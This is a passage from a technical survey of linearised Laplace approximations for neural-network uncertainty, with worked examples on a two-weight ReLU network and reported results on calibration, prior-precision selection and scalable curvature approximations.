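The second step is to approximate the posterior by a Gaussian centred at $w^*$. The Laplace approximation sets the precision of this Gaussian to the curvature of the negative log posterior at its minimum. For one training example with loss $\ell_n=-\log p(y_n\mid x_n,w)$, the chain rule splits the curvature in two:

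$$\nabla_w^2\ell_n=J_n^\top H_nJ_n+\sum_c\frac{\partial\ell_n}{\partial f_c}\nabla_w^2f_c(x_n).$$

Here $J_n$ is the Jacobian at $x_n$, and $H_n$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The second term requires second derivatives of the network for every pair of weights. It can also make the total curvature negative in some directions, and a matrix with negative curvature cannot be a precision matrix. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix leaves this term out:

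$$G=\sum_nJ_n^\top H_nJ_n.$$

For squared error and cross-entropy, $G$ has no negative curvature in any direction. Adding the prior precision $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible, and the Jacobian at a new input converts the weight covariance into an output covariance:

$$\Sigma=(G+\lambda I)^{-1},\qquad V(x)=J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top.$$

In regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, $H_n=1/\sigma^2$. The prediction is Gaussian with mean $f(x,w^*)$ and variance $V(x)+\sigma^2$, of which $V(x)$ is the epistemic part.

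Leaving out the network's second derivatives is the same approximation as linearising it, since a linear function's second derivatives are zero. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, proves that if a model is linear in its weights, with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, its posterior is exactly Gaussian with precision $G+\lambda I$. The linearised objective has the same gradient at $w^*$ as the original, so its minimum is also at $w^*$ if training has converged.

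If training stopped early, the linearised model's best weights differ from the trained network's weights. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, refitted the linearised model starting from the trained weights. On eight small classification datasets, refitting lowered the negative log-likelihood on four and raised it on three.

### A network with two weights

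Consider the network $f(x)=w_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_1x)$, with standard normal priors on both weights, noise variance 0.1 and one observation, $y=1.1$ at $x=1$. The MAP weights are $(1,1)$, which give an output of 1 at $x=1$ and a residual of 0.1. At these weights, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is $0.1/0.1=1$, and the gradient of the log-prior is $-1$, so the two cancel.

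For positive $x$, the derivative with respect to each weight is $x$, so $J(x)=(x,x)$. The one observation contributes $10\,J(1)^\top J(1)$ to the curvature, and the prior contributes the identity matrix:

$$G+I=\begin{pmatrix}11&10\\10&11\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1{21}\begin{pmatrix}11&-10\\-10&11\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output variance is $x^2(11+11-20)/21=2x^2/21$, which is 0.095 at $x=1$ and 0.857 at $x=3$. Including the second-derivative term would change the off-diagonal entries of the precision matrix from 10 to 9 and the output variance to $0.1x^2$, so the Gauss-Newton approximation makes little difference here.

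For negative $x$ the unit is off, so the output is zero and small changes to either weight leave it at zero. Hence $J(x)=(0,0)$, and linearised Laplace gives zero variance on the side where it has no data. At $x=-3$, the network's output has variance 4.5 under the prior and 0.20 under the exact posterior, computed by numerical integration. The exact posterior variance is positive because $w_1$ has a 2.2 per cent probability of being negative, in which case the unit is on for negative inputs. The linear approximation misses this possibility because no small change to $w_1=1$ can switch the unit on there.

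### Classification

With a softmax output, $H_n=\text{diag}(p_n)-p_np_n^\top$, where $p_n$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities. For two classes with the log-odds as the single output, this becomes $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an example classified with 50 per cent confidence and 0.0099 at 99 per cent. About 25 examples at 99 per cent confidence therefore reduce the variance as much as one at 50 per cent with the same Jacobian.

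The linearised outputs (logits) are Gaussian, but the class probabilities are not, and the average of the softmax over a Gaussian has no closed form. One can sample logits and average the resulting probabilities, or use the probit approximation. For two classes, let the logit $a$ have mean $m$ and variance $v$. The approximation replaces the logistic function $s(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ by the normal distribution function $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$, which has the same slope at zero and an exact average over a Gaussian. Converting the result back to a logistic function gives

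$$\int s(a)\,\mathcal N(a;m,v)\,da\approx s\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

A logit of 2 with no variance gives a probability of 0.88, and a variance of 4 lowers it to 0.78. Accounting for the variance never moves the probability across one half, so in two-class problems it changes the confidence but not the predicted class.

With more than two classes, the usual extension divides each logit $m_c$ by $\sqrt{1+\pi v_c/8}$ before applying the softmax, where $v_c$ is the variance of that logit. This ignores covariances between logits and can change the predicted class. The result also changes if a constant is added to every logit before rescaling, although the softmax of the original logits does not. For two logits with means 2 and 1 and variances 4 and 0, the extension gives the first class a probability of 0.56. Subtracting 2 from both logits raises this to 0.73, whereas the two-class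 formula applied to their difference gives 0.65 both times.

### The same variance from the tangent kernel

Because the linearised network is linear in its weights, the variance $V(x)$ also has a Gaussian process form. Stack the training Jacobians in a matrix $J_X$ and the matrices $H_n$ in a block-diagonal matrix $H$. A standard matrix identity gives

$$(J_X^\top HJ_X+\lambda I)^{-1}=\frac1\lambda I-\frac1{\lambda^2}J_X^\top\Big(H^{-1}+\frac1\lambda J_XJ_X^\top\Big)^{-1}J_X.$$

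Multiplying by $J(x)$ on the left and $J(x)^\top$ on the right turns every term into an inner product of Jacobians. With $k(x,x')=J(x)J(x')^\top/\lambda$, the tangent kernel divided by the prior precision, the variance becomes

$$V(x)=k(x,x)-k(x,X)\big(K+H^{-1}\big)^{-1}k(X,x),$$

where $K=k(X,X)$ holds the covariances among the training inputs. In regression, this is the Gaussian process variance formula from the first section. (For a softmax, $H$ has no inverse, but an equivalent formula avoids it.) In the two-weight network, $k(x,x')=2xx'$ for positive inputs, and the variance is $2x^2-4x^2/2.1=2x^2/21$, as before.

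The equivalent Gaussian process has an unusual prior mean, $f(x,w^*)-J(x)w^*$, which is the linearised network evaluated at zero weights. In the example, this is $-x$ for positive $x$, although the real network outputs zero when its weights are zero. The prior mean and covariance depend on $w^*$, and therefore on the training labels, so this function-space prior does not describe beliefs held before seeing the data.

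The weight form takes less time and memory when there are fewer weights than training outputs, and the function form takes less when there are more. The weight form inverts a matrix with a row for each of the $P$ weights, and the function form inverts one with a row for each of the $NC$ training outputs ($N$ examples times $C$ classes). Inversion time grows with the cube of the number of rows, and memory with its square. For a network with 44,000 weights trained on the 60,000 MNIST digits, the weight form's matrix takes about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, while the function form's matrix, with 600,000 rows, takes 1.4 terabytes. For 500 measurements with one output each, the function form's matrix takes only one megabyte, however many weights the network has.

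Treating the classes as independent replaces the large function-space matrix with $C$ smaller matrices of width $N$. Immer and colleagues put the practical limit of the full weight-space form at around ten thousand weights, so applications to larger networks use a simplified curvature or a subset of the data.

### Why sampling the weights underfits

Instead of using the linearised network for prediction, one could draw weights from the same Gaussian, run the original network with each draw and average the outputs. This looks more faithful to the network, but the results are usually much worse. For the two-weight example, the outputs under the three distributions are:

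| | Mean at $x=1$ | Variance at $x=1$ | Mean at $x=-3$ | Variance at $x=-3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Linearised Laplace | 1.00 | 0.095 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampled Laplace | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

At the training input, the observed label is 1.1 and the trained network outputs 1, but the average output over sampled weights is only 0.59, so the sampled version underfits the one observation. Its variance at $x=-3$ is non-zero, but about five times too large.

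Immer and colleagues attribute the underfitting to a mismatch between the model used for inference and the model used for prediction. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the curvature of the linearised network, so the Gaussian is a posterior over that network's weights, and predictions should come from the same network. They illustrate this with a classifier that has two weights and the output $5\tanh(wx+b)$, fitted to labels that switch from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo finds essentially no posterior probability for negative slopes $w$, but the Gaussian is symmetric around the MAP slope and extends below zero. With a negative slope sampled from this Gaussian, the original network predicts the classes the wrong way round. The linearised network extrapolates from its behaviour at the MAP weights, so the same sample distorts its predictions much less.

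On CIFAR-10, the trained (MAP) network had 80.9 per cent accuracy. Sampling its weights from a Gaussian reduced this to 21.7 per cent, while linearised predictions from the same Gaussian had 81.4 per cent. Linearising also improved the detection of SVHN images, a semantic shift, raising the AUROC from the MAP network's 0.79 to 0.84. But its expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 test images was 0.084, worse than the MAP network's 0.066. The function form, fitted to 3,200 images, reduced the error to 0.017. Immer and colleagues attribute this improvement to the function form's use of all covariances between weights, since their weight form ignored those between layers.

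An earlier method by Ritter and colleagues sampled weights with little loss of accuracy, but Immer and colleagues point out that it used damping, an extra approximation that shrinks the posterior covariance. Samples then stay close to the MAP weights, where the original and linearised networks agree. With damping, sampling gave 80.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

A small experiment in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) supports this for regression. They fitted a network to noisy samples of a sine wave and chose the prior precision and noise level in four different ways. With the full curvature matrix, linearised predictions had a lower negative log-likelihood than non-linearised ones in all four cases (0.85 against 4.30 in one). With only the diagonal, each type of prediction was better in two cases.

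### Weights that compute the same function

*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) traces the underfitting to the geometry of weight space and illustrates this with the same two-weight network. Multiplying $w_1$ by a positive number and dividing $w_2$ by it leaves the function unchanged, so all positive weights with $w_1w_2=1$ give the same function as the MAP weights. These weights form a curve whose tangent at $(1,1)$ has direction $(1,-1)$.

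A small step along the tangent leaves the output unchanged to first order, so the observation adds no curvature in that direction and the variance stays at its prior value of 1. Along $(1,1)$, where the output does change, the variance is only $1/21$. The large variance along the tangent is harmless in the linearised network because the output is constant there. In the original network, however, moving to $(1+t,1-t)$ changes the output at $x=1$ to $1-t^2$ for $t>-1$. One standard deviation corresponds to $t=1/\sqrt2$, which halves the output. Samples along this tangent account for nearly all of the fall in the mean.

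In general, these directions make up the kernel (null space) of $G$, the set of weight changes that leave the linearised outputs at every training input unchanged. A network with more weights than training outputs must have many such changes. Roy and colleagues tested their explanation by computing $G$ from different numbers of MNIST images. As the number rose and the kernel shrank, sampled weights classified the training images more accurately. However, adding images also increases the curvature in the remaining directions, which concentrates the posterior there, so the test does not isolate the kernel's effect.

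This account also suggests why linearising helps less when one keeps only the diagonal of $G$. The diagonal matrix does not have the same kernel as the Jacobian, so the directions of large variance no longer match those that leave the linearised network's output unchanged.

### Laplace diffusion and its results

Roy and colleagues propose Laplace diffusion, an alternative that predicts with the original network. It replaces the single draw from a Gaussian with many small random steps. At each step it recomputes $G$ at the current weights, finds the directions with the largest curvature and moves randomly within them. The directions therefore change as the weights move, whereas sampled Laplace uses only the curvature at the MAP weights. In the two-weight network, every step from $(1,1)$ goes along the diagonal $w_1=w_2$. Even a single large step, with variance $1/21$, gives a mean output of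 1.02 at $x=1$, compared with 0.59 for sampled Laplace.

They compared the methods on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and on CIFAR-10. Their extended comparison gives these accuracies on ordinary test images:

| | Sampled Laplace | Linearised Laplace | Laplace diffusion | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.7% | 93.0% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
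| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 91.3% |

The diffusion removes most of the underfitting but does not clearly improve on the trained network alone (MAP). On CIFAR-10, its negative log-likelihood was 0.40, against 0.33 for MAP, and its AUROC for detecting SVHN was 0.862, against 0.878. Roy and colleagues tuned the prior precision for sampled Laplace and used the same value for all three Laplace methods, which puts linearised Laplace at a disadvantage in the comparison.

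To test covariate shift, Roy and colleagues rotated the test images in all three datasets by increasing angles and plotted negative log-likelihood and calibration error at each angle. On rotated MNIST, the diffusion did better than both sampled and linearised Laplace on these measures, and they report similar results on the other two datasets. Sampled Laplace already fitted the unrotated digits badly. They describe the diffusion only as competitive with a wider set of methods, including MAP, and give no numerical values for the rotated images.

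The reported calibration errors cannot follow the standard definition of expected calibration error (ECE), which weights each bin by its number of predictions. On ordinary MNIST images, the diffusion had 98.6 per cent accuracy and 98.8 per cent average confidence. The gap between accuracy and confidence in a bin is at most the bin's error rate plus its average shortfall from full confidence, so the standard ECE could not exceed $0.014+0.012=0.026$. The reported value is 0.146. If all bins counted equally, a few uncertain predictions could dominate the figure.

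Restricting the steps to high-curvature directions can understate the variance under covariate shift, because weight changes that leave the training outputs unchanged can still change the output at a new input. In the straight-line model from the previous section, the only observation is at $x=1$, so raising the intercept and lowering the slope by the same amount leaves the fit unchanged but moves the prediction at $x=3$. That direction contributes 4.0 of the total variance of 7.2 at $x=3$. Linearised Laplace includes this contribution, whereas a method confined to the other direction would give only 3.2. Roy and colleagues themselves prove that random movement among weights with identical training outputs gives zero variance at the training inputs and positive variance at any new input where those weights produce different outputs.

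Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, show that a linearised method's predictive intervals can cover too few held-out points when the method keeps only the directions of highest curvature. They fitted a network with 2,701 weights to a noisy sum of two sine waves. With 1,000 training points, sampling the weights moved the mean prediction away from the trained network's prediction, and linearising brought it back. But with 50 directions, the linearised 95 per cent intervals covered only about 40 per cent of held-out points. With 100 training points, they covered about 75 per cent.

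Edeling and Coveney argue that the intervals are narrow because the posterior variance in the leading directions shrinks as data accumulate. To correct this, they divide the log-likelihood by the number of training points. Sampling in two directions was then enough to reach the target coverage on the same problem, and the intervals were essentially the same with 50 training points as with 1,000. The scaling improves coverage on data like the training data, but the variance no longer behaves like epistemic uncertainty, which should decrease with more data.

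### Ensembles of wide networks

The tangent kernel also describes what happens when one trains many very wide networks from different random weights. As width grows, training moves each weight so little that the Jacobian stays almost constant, and the network behaves like its linearisation around the starting weights. Let $\Theta$ be the tangent kernel and $f_0$ the function that a network computes before training. After training to convergence with squared error, the network's function is

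$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

Every member of the ensemble fits the training labels exactly, but their predictions differ elsewhere because they started from different functions. The average of these predictions over starting functions is the posterior mean of a noise-free Gaussian process with prior covariance $\Theta$. The variance would also match if the starting functions had covariance $\Theta$, but their covariance is the infinite-width kernel of the previous section, which is generally smaller. If it were half of $\Theta$ everywhere, the ensemble's variance would be half that of the Gaussian process.

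A standard ensemble of this kind therefore does not sample from a Gaussian process posterior, as He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) note in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*. They add a fixed random function to each member before training to supply the missing covariance. In the infinite-width limit, the modified ensemble samples from the posterior, and its predictions are provably more conservative than a standard ensemble's.

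This theory long applied mainly to regression. With cross-entropy and labels that give one class a probability of 1, the loss keeps falling as the logits grow, so the weights move far from their starting values and the tangent kernel changes. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) prove that the linear approximation holds if training either includes a penalty $\tfrac\beta2\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2$ on the distance from the starting weights $w_0$ or uses labels that give every class nonzero probability, as in label smoothing. In both cases, the gap between the network's logits and those of its linearisation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width, although with label smoothing this holds only up to a constant added to all logits.

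With the distance penalty, each trained network is a MAP estimate under a Gaussian process prior centred on its own starting function. Plenk and colleagues compare the resulting ensemble with the Laplace approximation to the Gaussian process posterior. If the starting functions have covariance $\Theta$, the Laplace variance is at least as large as the approximate ensemble variance at every input. A smaller starting covariance reduces the ensemble variance further.

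For a single training example with kernel value $\theta$ and loss curvature $h$, the two variances at that input are

$$V_{\text{Laplace}}=\frac{\theta\beta}{\theta h+\beta},\qquad V_{\text{ensemble}}=\frac{\theta\beta^2}{(\theta h+\beta)^2}.$$

With $\theta=2$ and $\beta=1$, an example classified with 50 per cent confidence has $h=0.25$, which gives a Laplace variance of 1.33 and an ensemble variance of 0.89. The regression values from the two-weight example, $\theta=2$ and $h=10$, give a Laplace variance of 0.095 and an ensemble variance of 0.0045. The ensemble's variance is so small because all its members fit the same noisy label, so the noise in that label adds no variance between them.

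Plenk and colleagues checked the conditions by training a four-layer network to separate odd from even MNIST digits. The tangent kernel diverged with ordinary labels, changed noticeably before settling with label smoothing, and stayed almost constant with $\beta=0.01$. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead of their starting values, so the result for the distance penalty does not directly apply to it. A constant kernel also rules out feature learning, so if the members of an ordinary ensemble learn different features, they may disagree more than this theory predicts.

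## Setting the prior strength and reducing the cost

The two practical problems with linearised Laplace are choosing the prior precision $\lambda$ and inverting the very large matrix $G+\lambda I$. Choices that make little difference to the variance near the training data can change it greatly further away.

### Why the precision matters most under shift

The eigenvectors $u_i$ of the curvature matrix $G$ are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues $\gamma_i$ measure how strongly the training data constrain them. The posterior variance along $u_i$ is $1/(\gamma_i+\lambda)$, so a network with one output has epistemic variance

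$$V(x)=\sum_i\frac{(J(x)u_i)^2}{\gamma_i+\lambda}.$$

The choice of $\lambda$ hardly matters in directions that the data constrain strongly, because $\gamma_i$ is much larger than $\lambda$ there. In a direction with $\gamma_i=0$, the posterior variance is $1/\lambda$, the same as under the prior. Such a direction adds no predictive variance at the training inputs but may add a lot at a new input.

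The straight-line model from earlier, with one observation at $x=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, has variance 0.8 at $x=1$ and 7.2 at $x=3$. Halving $\lambda$ raises the variance by 11 per cent at $x=1$, to 0.89, and by about 60 per cent at $x=3$, to 11.6. Validation data that resemble the training data are therefore a weak guide to the right $\lambda$ for shifted inputs.

### The marginal likelihood and MacKay's update

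The marginal likelihood, or evidence, is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior:

$$p(\mathcal D\mid\lambda)=\int p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w\mid\lambda)\,dw.$$

Choosing the $\lambda$ that maximises it requires no validation set. The Laplace approximation replaces the logarithm of the integrand by a quadratic around the MAP weights $w^*$. The Gaussian integral then contributes $-\tfrac12\sum_i\log(\gamma_i+\lambda)$ and the normalising constant of the prior contributes $\tfrac P2\log\lambda$, which together give

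$$\log p(\mathcal D\mid\lambda)\approx\log p(\mathcal D\mid w^*)-\frac\lambda2\lVert w^*\rVert^2-\frac12\sum_i\log\Big(1+\frac{\gamma_i}\lambda\Big).$$

The second term penalises a prior too narrow for the trained weights. The last term penalises a prior much wider than the posterior. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero, with $w^*$ and the eigenvalues held fixed, gives

$$\lambda\lVert w^*\rVert^2=\sum_i\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\lambda}.$$

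The sum on the right is the effective number of parameters. A direction that the data determine well adds almost 1 to it, and an unconstrained direction adds 0. MacKay's update, which dates from 1992, evaluates the sum at the current precision and divides by the squared size of the weights:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\frac1{\lVert w^*\rVert^2}\sum_i\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\lambda}.$$

In the network $w_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_1x)$, the MAP weights are $(1,1)$, so $\lVert w^*\rVert^2=2$. The curvature is 20 along $(1,1)$ and 0 along $(1,-1)$. Starting from a prior precision of $\lambda=1$, the effective number of parameters is $20/21=0.952$, and the updated prior precision is $0.952/2=0.476$. The variance in the observed direction barely changes, from $1/21=0.0476$ to $1/20.476=0.0488$, but in the unobserved direction it rises from 1 to 2.1. Repeating the update with the same weights converges to a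 prior precision of 0.488.

The larger variance is still harmless in the linearised network, but it would make sampled Laplace worse. Moving the weights one standard deviation along that direction now lowers the original network's output at $x=1$ to about −0.05 instead of 0.5.

The update estimates $\lambda$ only from directions that the training data constrain, which is a limitation under covariate shift. At the MAP weights, the gradient of the log-likelihood equals $\lambda w^*$, so $w^*$ is a combination of the training Jacobians and has no component in any unconstrained direction. Those directions therefore add nothing to either side of MacKay's equation. Using the estimate for them assumes that their weights would be of similar size, an assumption that cannot be tested on the training data.

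### Unfinished training and normalisation layers

MacKay alternated between updating the precision and retraining the network. Retraining a modern network after every update takes too much computation, so users typically keep the trained weights and compute only the precision. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can fail badly, because the formula assumes that the weights minimise the penalised loss. Modern training rarely reaches a minimum, since it uses random batches and often stops when performance on validation data peaks.

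Suppose training of the two-weight network stops at $(2,0.5)$ instead of $(1,1)$. The output for positive inputs is the same, but the squared size of the weights is now 4.25 and the non-zero curvature is 42.5. One update from $\lambda=1$ gives a precision of 0.23 and a variance of 4.35 in the unobserved direction, more than twice the earlier value.

Antorán and colleagues keep the Jacobian and curvature of the trained network but replace the trained weights in the evidence formula with those that minimise the penalised loss of the linearised network. Finding these weights is a convex problem, much easier than training the network. The method alternates between finding them and choosing $\lambda$, while the trained network still supplies the mean prediction. In the example with weights $(2,0.5)$, the precision settles at 0.99. Linearising at $(1,1)$ gives 0.46, so the precision still depends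 on where training stopped.

In their experiments, the predictive distributions from the original and corrected formulas moved further apart as training continued, so longer training did not solve the problem.

Normalisation layers cause a different failure. Batch normalisation, for example, divides a unit's activations by their standard deviation, so multiplying the weights that feed into it by any $k>0$ leaves the output unchanged. The penalised loss then has no minimum, because shrinking those weights always lowers the penalty without affecting the fit. The scale of those weights at the end of training depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

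When all the weights share a single prior precision, this arbitrary scale affects the predictive variance. Multiplying the normalised weights by 10 divides their Jacobian entries by 10, so for a given $\lambda$ their contribution to the output's prior variance falls by a factor of 100. Antorán and colleagues give each normalised group of weights its own precision, in practice one per layer. They prove that the best precision for a group scaled by $k$ is proportional to $1/k^2$, which cancels the change in the Jacobian. Separate precisions for $w_1$ and $w_2$ would likewise remove the dependence on the stopping point in the example above.

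They measured both changes by the negative log-likelihood on test data. The mean predictions were the same in every comparison, so the differences in likelihood come only from the variances.

| Network and task | Original formula, one precision | Original formula, one per layer | Corrected formula, one precision | Corrected formula, one per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, digits as point clouds | 0.310 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
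| ResNet, 46,000 weights, MNIST | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| U-Net, image reconstruction | −1.164 | −1.703 | −1.793 | −2.240 |
| ResNet-50, 23 million weights, CIFAR-10 | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.190 | 0.194 |

Correcting the weights had the larger effect on both ResNets, but on the transformer either change alone was enough. Dropping the constant term of the linearised network lowered the ResNet-50 figure further, to 0.109. The test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so these gains do not show that the chosen precision suits shifted inputs.

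### The main ways to reduce the cost

For the ResNet-50 in the table, the full curvature matrix would take about two petabytes. The approximations below avoid storing it. Computational requirements are for a network with one output, $P$ weights and $N$ training examples, and omit constant factors.

| Approximation | Stored numbers | Main cost | Variance in unconstrained directions |
|---|---|---|---|
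| None (full matrix) | $P^2$ | $NP^2+P^3$ | Equals the prior variance |
| Last layer only, with $r$ weights | $r^2$ | $Nr^2+r^3$ | Removed for all earlier layers |
| Subnetwork of $k$ chosen weights | $k^2$ | $NP$ to choose them, then $Nk^2+k^3$ | Removed for all other weights |
| Diagonal of the matrix | $P$ | $NP$ | Often reduced |
| Kronecker factors, for a layer with $a$ inputs and $b$ outputs | $a^2+b^2$ per layer | $N(a^2+b^2)+a^3+b^3$ per layer | Often reduced |
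| Low rank, with $m$ directions | $mP$ | $m$ products of the matrix with a vector | Removed, or set to the prior variance |
| Nyström kernel, with $q$ training inputs | $q^2$, plus $qP$ for their Jacobians | $NqP+Nq^2+q^3$ | Removed unless added back |
| $S$ posterior samples | $SP$ | One optimisation per sample | Kept, with sampling error |

### Last layers and subnetworks

Last-layer methods treat every earlier weight as known exactly. The variance then depends on an input only through its last-layer features, the activations that enter the final layer. If the earlier layers map a shifted image to the same features as a familiar one, both images get the same variance.

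A subnetwork method instead chooses $k$ weights from anywhere in the network and fixes the others at their trained values. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, prove that every such choice underestimates the average variance of the full method and that adding weights never increases the gap. Fixing weights has the same effect as conditioning a Gaussian on some of its variables, which cannot raise the variance of the rest. The subnetwork variance therefore cannot exceed the full method's variance at any input, including shifted ones.

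An older selection rule keeps the weights with the lowest curvature, whose values are the most uncertain. Raha and colleagues argue that a weight can be very uncertain and still barely affect the output, so they propose keeping the weights with the largest average squared gradient of the output. A second version, Greedy-Laplace, starts with $2k$ such weights and picks $k$ of them one at a time, accounting for correlations between weights.

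They prove that, under conditions on the gradients and with equal prior variances, the gradient rule makes the best possible choice of $k$ weights as the training set grows, and the older rule makes the worst. Both results concern inputs from the training distribution, and the ranking of the two rules may change under covariate shift. For example, a weight with zero gradient at every training input has a posterior variance equal to its prior variance, and it may affect the output at a new input. The gradient rule ranks this weight last, while the older rule would keep it.

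In the straight-line model, the intercept and slope have the same squared gradient at the training input $x=1$, so the gradient rule cannot rank them. At $x=3$, the full model gives a variance of 7.2, while keeping only the slope gives 6.0 and keeping only the intercept gives 0.67. If the gradients were computed at $x=3$, the slope's squared gradient would be nine times the intercept's, and the rule would keep the slope. Raha and colleagues allow gradients to be computed at test inputs, which could help when unlabelled examples of the shifted data are available.

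The main experiments measured the gap in predictive standard deviation between each subnetwork and the full method over ten training runs. One network, with 98,801 weights, predicted a song's release year from 90 audio features. The other, with 1.73 million weights, sorted CIFAR-10 images into two groups of classes. On both, the two new rules came closer to the full method than the older rule did, and they matched or beat the last layer at similar subset sizes. Greedy-Laplace was clearly better than the simpler gradient rule on the larger network but almost no better on a smaller one of the same type.

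### Adding earlier layers to the last one

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, restore some of the variance that a last-layer method discards. Let $\phi(x)$ be the part of the Jacobian that belongs to the last layer, and $\psi(x)$ the much longer part that belongs to the earlier layers. They fit a matrix $A$ by least squares on the training inputs so that $\psi(x)\approx A\phi(x)$. With prior precision 1 and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance becomes

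$$V(x)=\phi(x)^\top\Big(\frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_n\phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top+(I+A^\top A)^{-1}\Big)^{-1}\phi(x).$$

An ordinary last layer has $I$ in place of $(I+A^\top A)^{-1}$. The extra term $A^\top A$ widens the prior on the last-layer weights, so the variance is never lower than an ordinary last layer's. The matrix to invert still has only $r$ rows, but fitting $A$ requires gradients for the earlier layers.

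In the two-weight network, both parts of the Jacobian equal $x$ for positive inputs, so $A=1$. The ordinary last layer gives a variance of $x^2/11$, and the enriched version gives $x^2/10.5=2x^2/21$, which equals the full result. A real network will not satisfy $\psi(x)=A\phi(x)$ everywhere. Because $A$ comes from the training inputs, the approximation may be poor under covariate shift. Two inputs with the same last-layer features also still get the same variance. The proof compares the method only with an ordinary last layer, so it gives no guarantee relative to the full method.

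Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested the method on five small regression datasets with 20 random seeds each. It lowered the negative log-likelihood on all five, for example from 3.39 to 3.10 for predicting concrete strength. Calculating the variance from only 40 per cent of the training data gave almost the same results.

They also tried the "wheel bandit", a task in which a program repeatedly chooses among options and only rarely meets a situation where one of them gives a high reward. If it underestimates its uncertainty, it may stop exploring before it finds that reward. In a hard version of the task, the total reward lost was 4.7 per cent of the loss from random choices, compared with 12.1 per cent for the ordinary last layer.

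Their wine experiment comes closest to covariate shift. They trained a network to predict the quality of red wines, then used its variance to tell red wines from white ones. The AUROC was 0.96, against 0.88 for the ordinary last layer. The AUROC measures only detection, and they do not report whether the variance matched the errors on white wines.

### Diagonal matrices and Kronecker factors

A diagonal approximation discards all correlations between weights. Kronecker factors keep some of the correlations within a layer by approximating the layer's block of $G$ as the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 200 inputs and 200 outputs has 40,000 weights, so its exact block has 1.6 billion entries, while the two factors have 80,000 in total.

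The usual Kronecker approximation ignores correlations between layers. Each layer of the two-weight network has only one weight, so the Kronecker and diagonal approximations coincide. Both replace the precision matrix with one that has 11 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The resulting variance is 0.091 in every direction, which is too high along the observed direction $(1,1)$, where the original matrix gives 0.048, and too low along the unobserved direction $(1,-1)$, where it gives 1. The Kronecker product can cause the same errors within a layer, since it assigns curvature to combinations of inputs and output gradients that never occurred together in training.

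### Low-rank and Nyström approximations

Low-rank methods keep only $m$ directions, usually those of highest curvature. The Lanczos algorithm finds them by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the curvature matrix. Each multiplication takes roughly one forward and one backward pass through the data and can be done without forming the matrix.

How the method treats the remaining directions is critical under covariate shift, because they have the largest posterior variance. Setting their variance to zero makes the network overconfident at new inputs, as in the straight-line model. Using the prior variance instead is exact for directions that the data don't constrain, but too high for any that they do.

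A Nyström approximation works with the tangent kernel instead. It chooses $q$ training inputs $Z$ and replaces the kernel by

$$\hat k(x,x')=k(x,Z)\,k(Z,Z)^{-1}\,k(Z,x').$$

If the Jacobian at a new input is orthogonal to those at the chosen inputs, $\hat k(x,x)=0$ and the approximate predictive variance is zero, although the exact variance may be large. In the straight-line model with $Z=\{1\}$, the approximation lowers the prior variance at $x=3$ from 20 to 16 and the posterior variance from 7.2 to 3.2. Adding back the missing prior variance, $k(x,x)-\hat k(x,x)=4$, restores the exact posterior variance in this case.

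### How much variance truncation loses

Fifen, Karambal and Hennig (2026), in *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra*, estimate the variance that a Lanczos approximation leaves out and add it back. They compute the correlation between the explored and unexplored directions from the last Lanczos step. They then give all remaining directions the same variance, chosen so that the total matches that of the exact inverse, which they estimate using short Lanczos runs from random starting vectors.

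They compared the resulting predictive distributions with the exact ones on a network with 11,878 weights for Fashion-MNIST and one with 672,890 weights for CIFAR-10. For both, they computed the curvature from 200 training images and scaled it up to the full dataset. The table gives the total predictive variance on test images as a multiple of the exact value, calculated from their reported log-variances, and the average KL divergence from the exact prediction. The corrected Lanczos method used 1,000 directions for Fashion-MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10.

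| Approximation | Fashion-MNIST: variance | Fashion-MNIST: KL | CIFAR-10: variance | CIFAR-10: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0.81 | 5.25 | 1.46 | 0.36 |
| Kronecker factors | 1.44 | 0.98 | 1.59 | 0.39 |
| Nyström | 0.38 | 7.90 | 1.08 | 0.38 |
| Corrected Lanczos | 1.07 | 0.016 | 1.00 | below 0.0001 |

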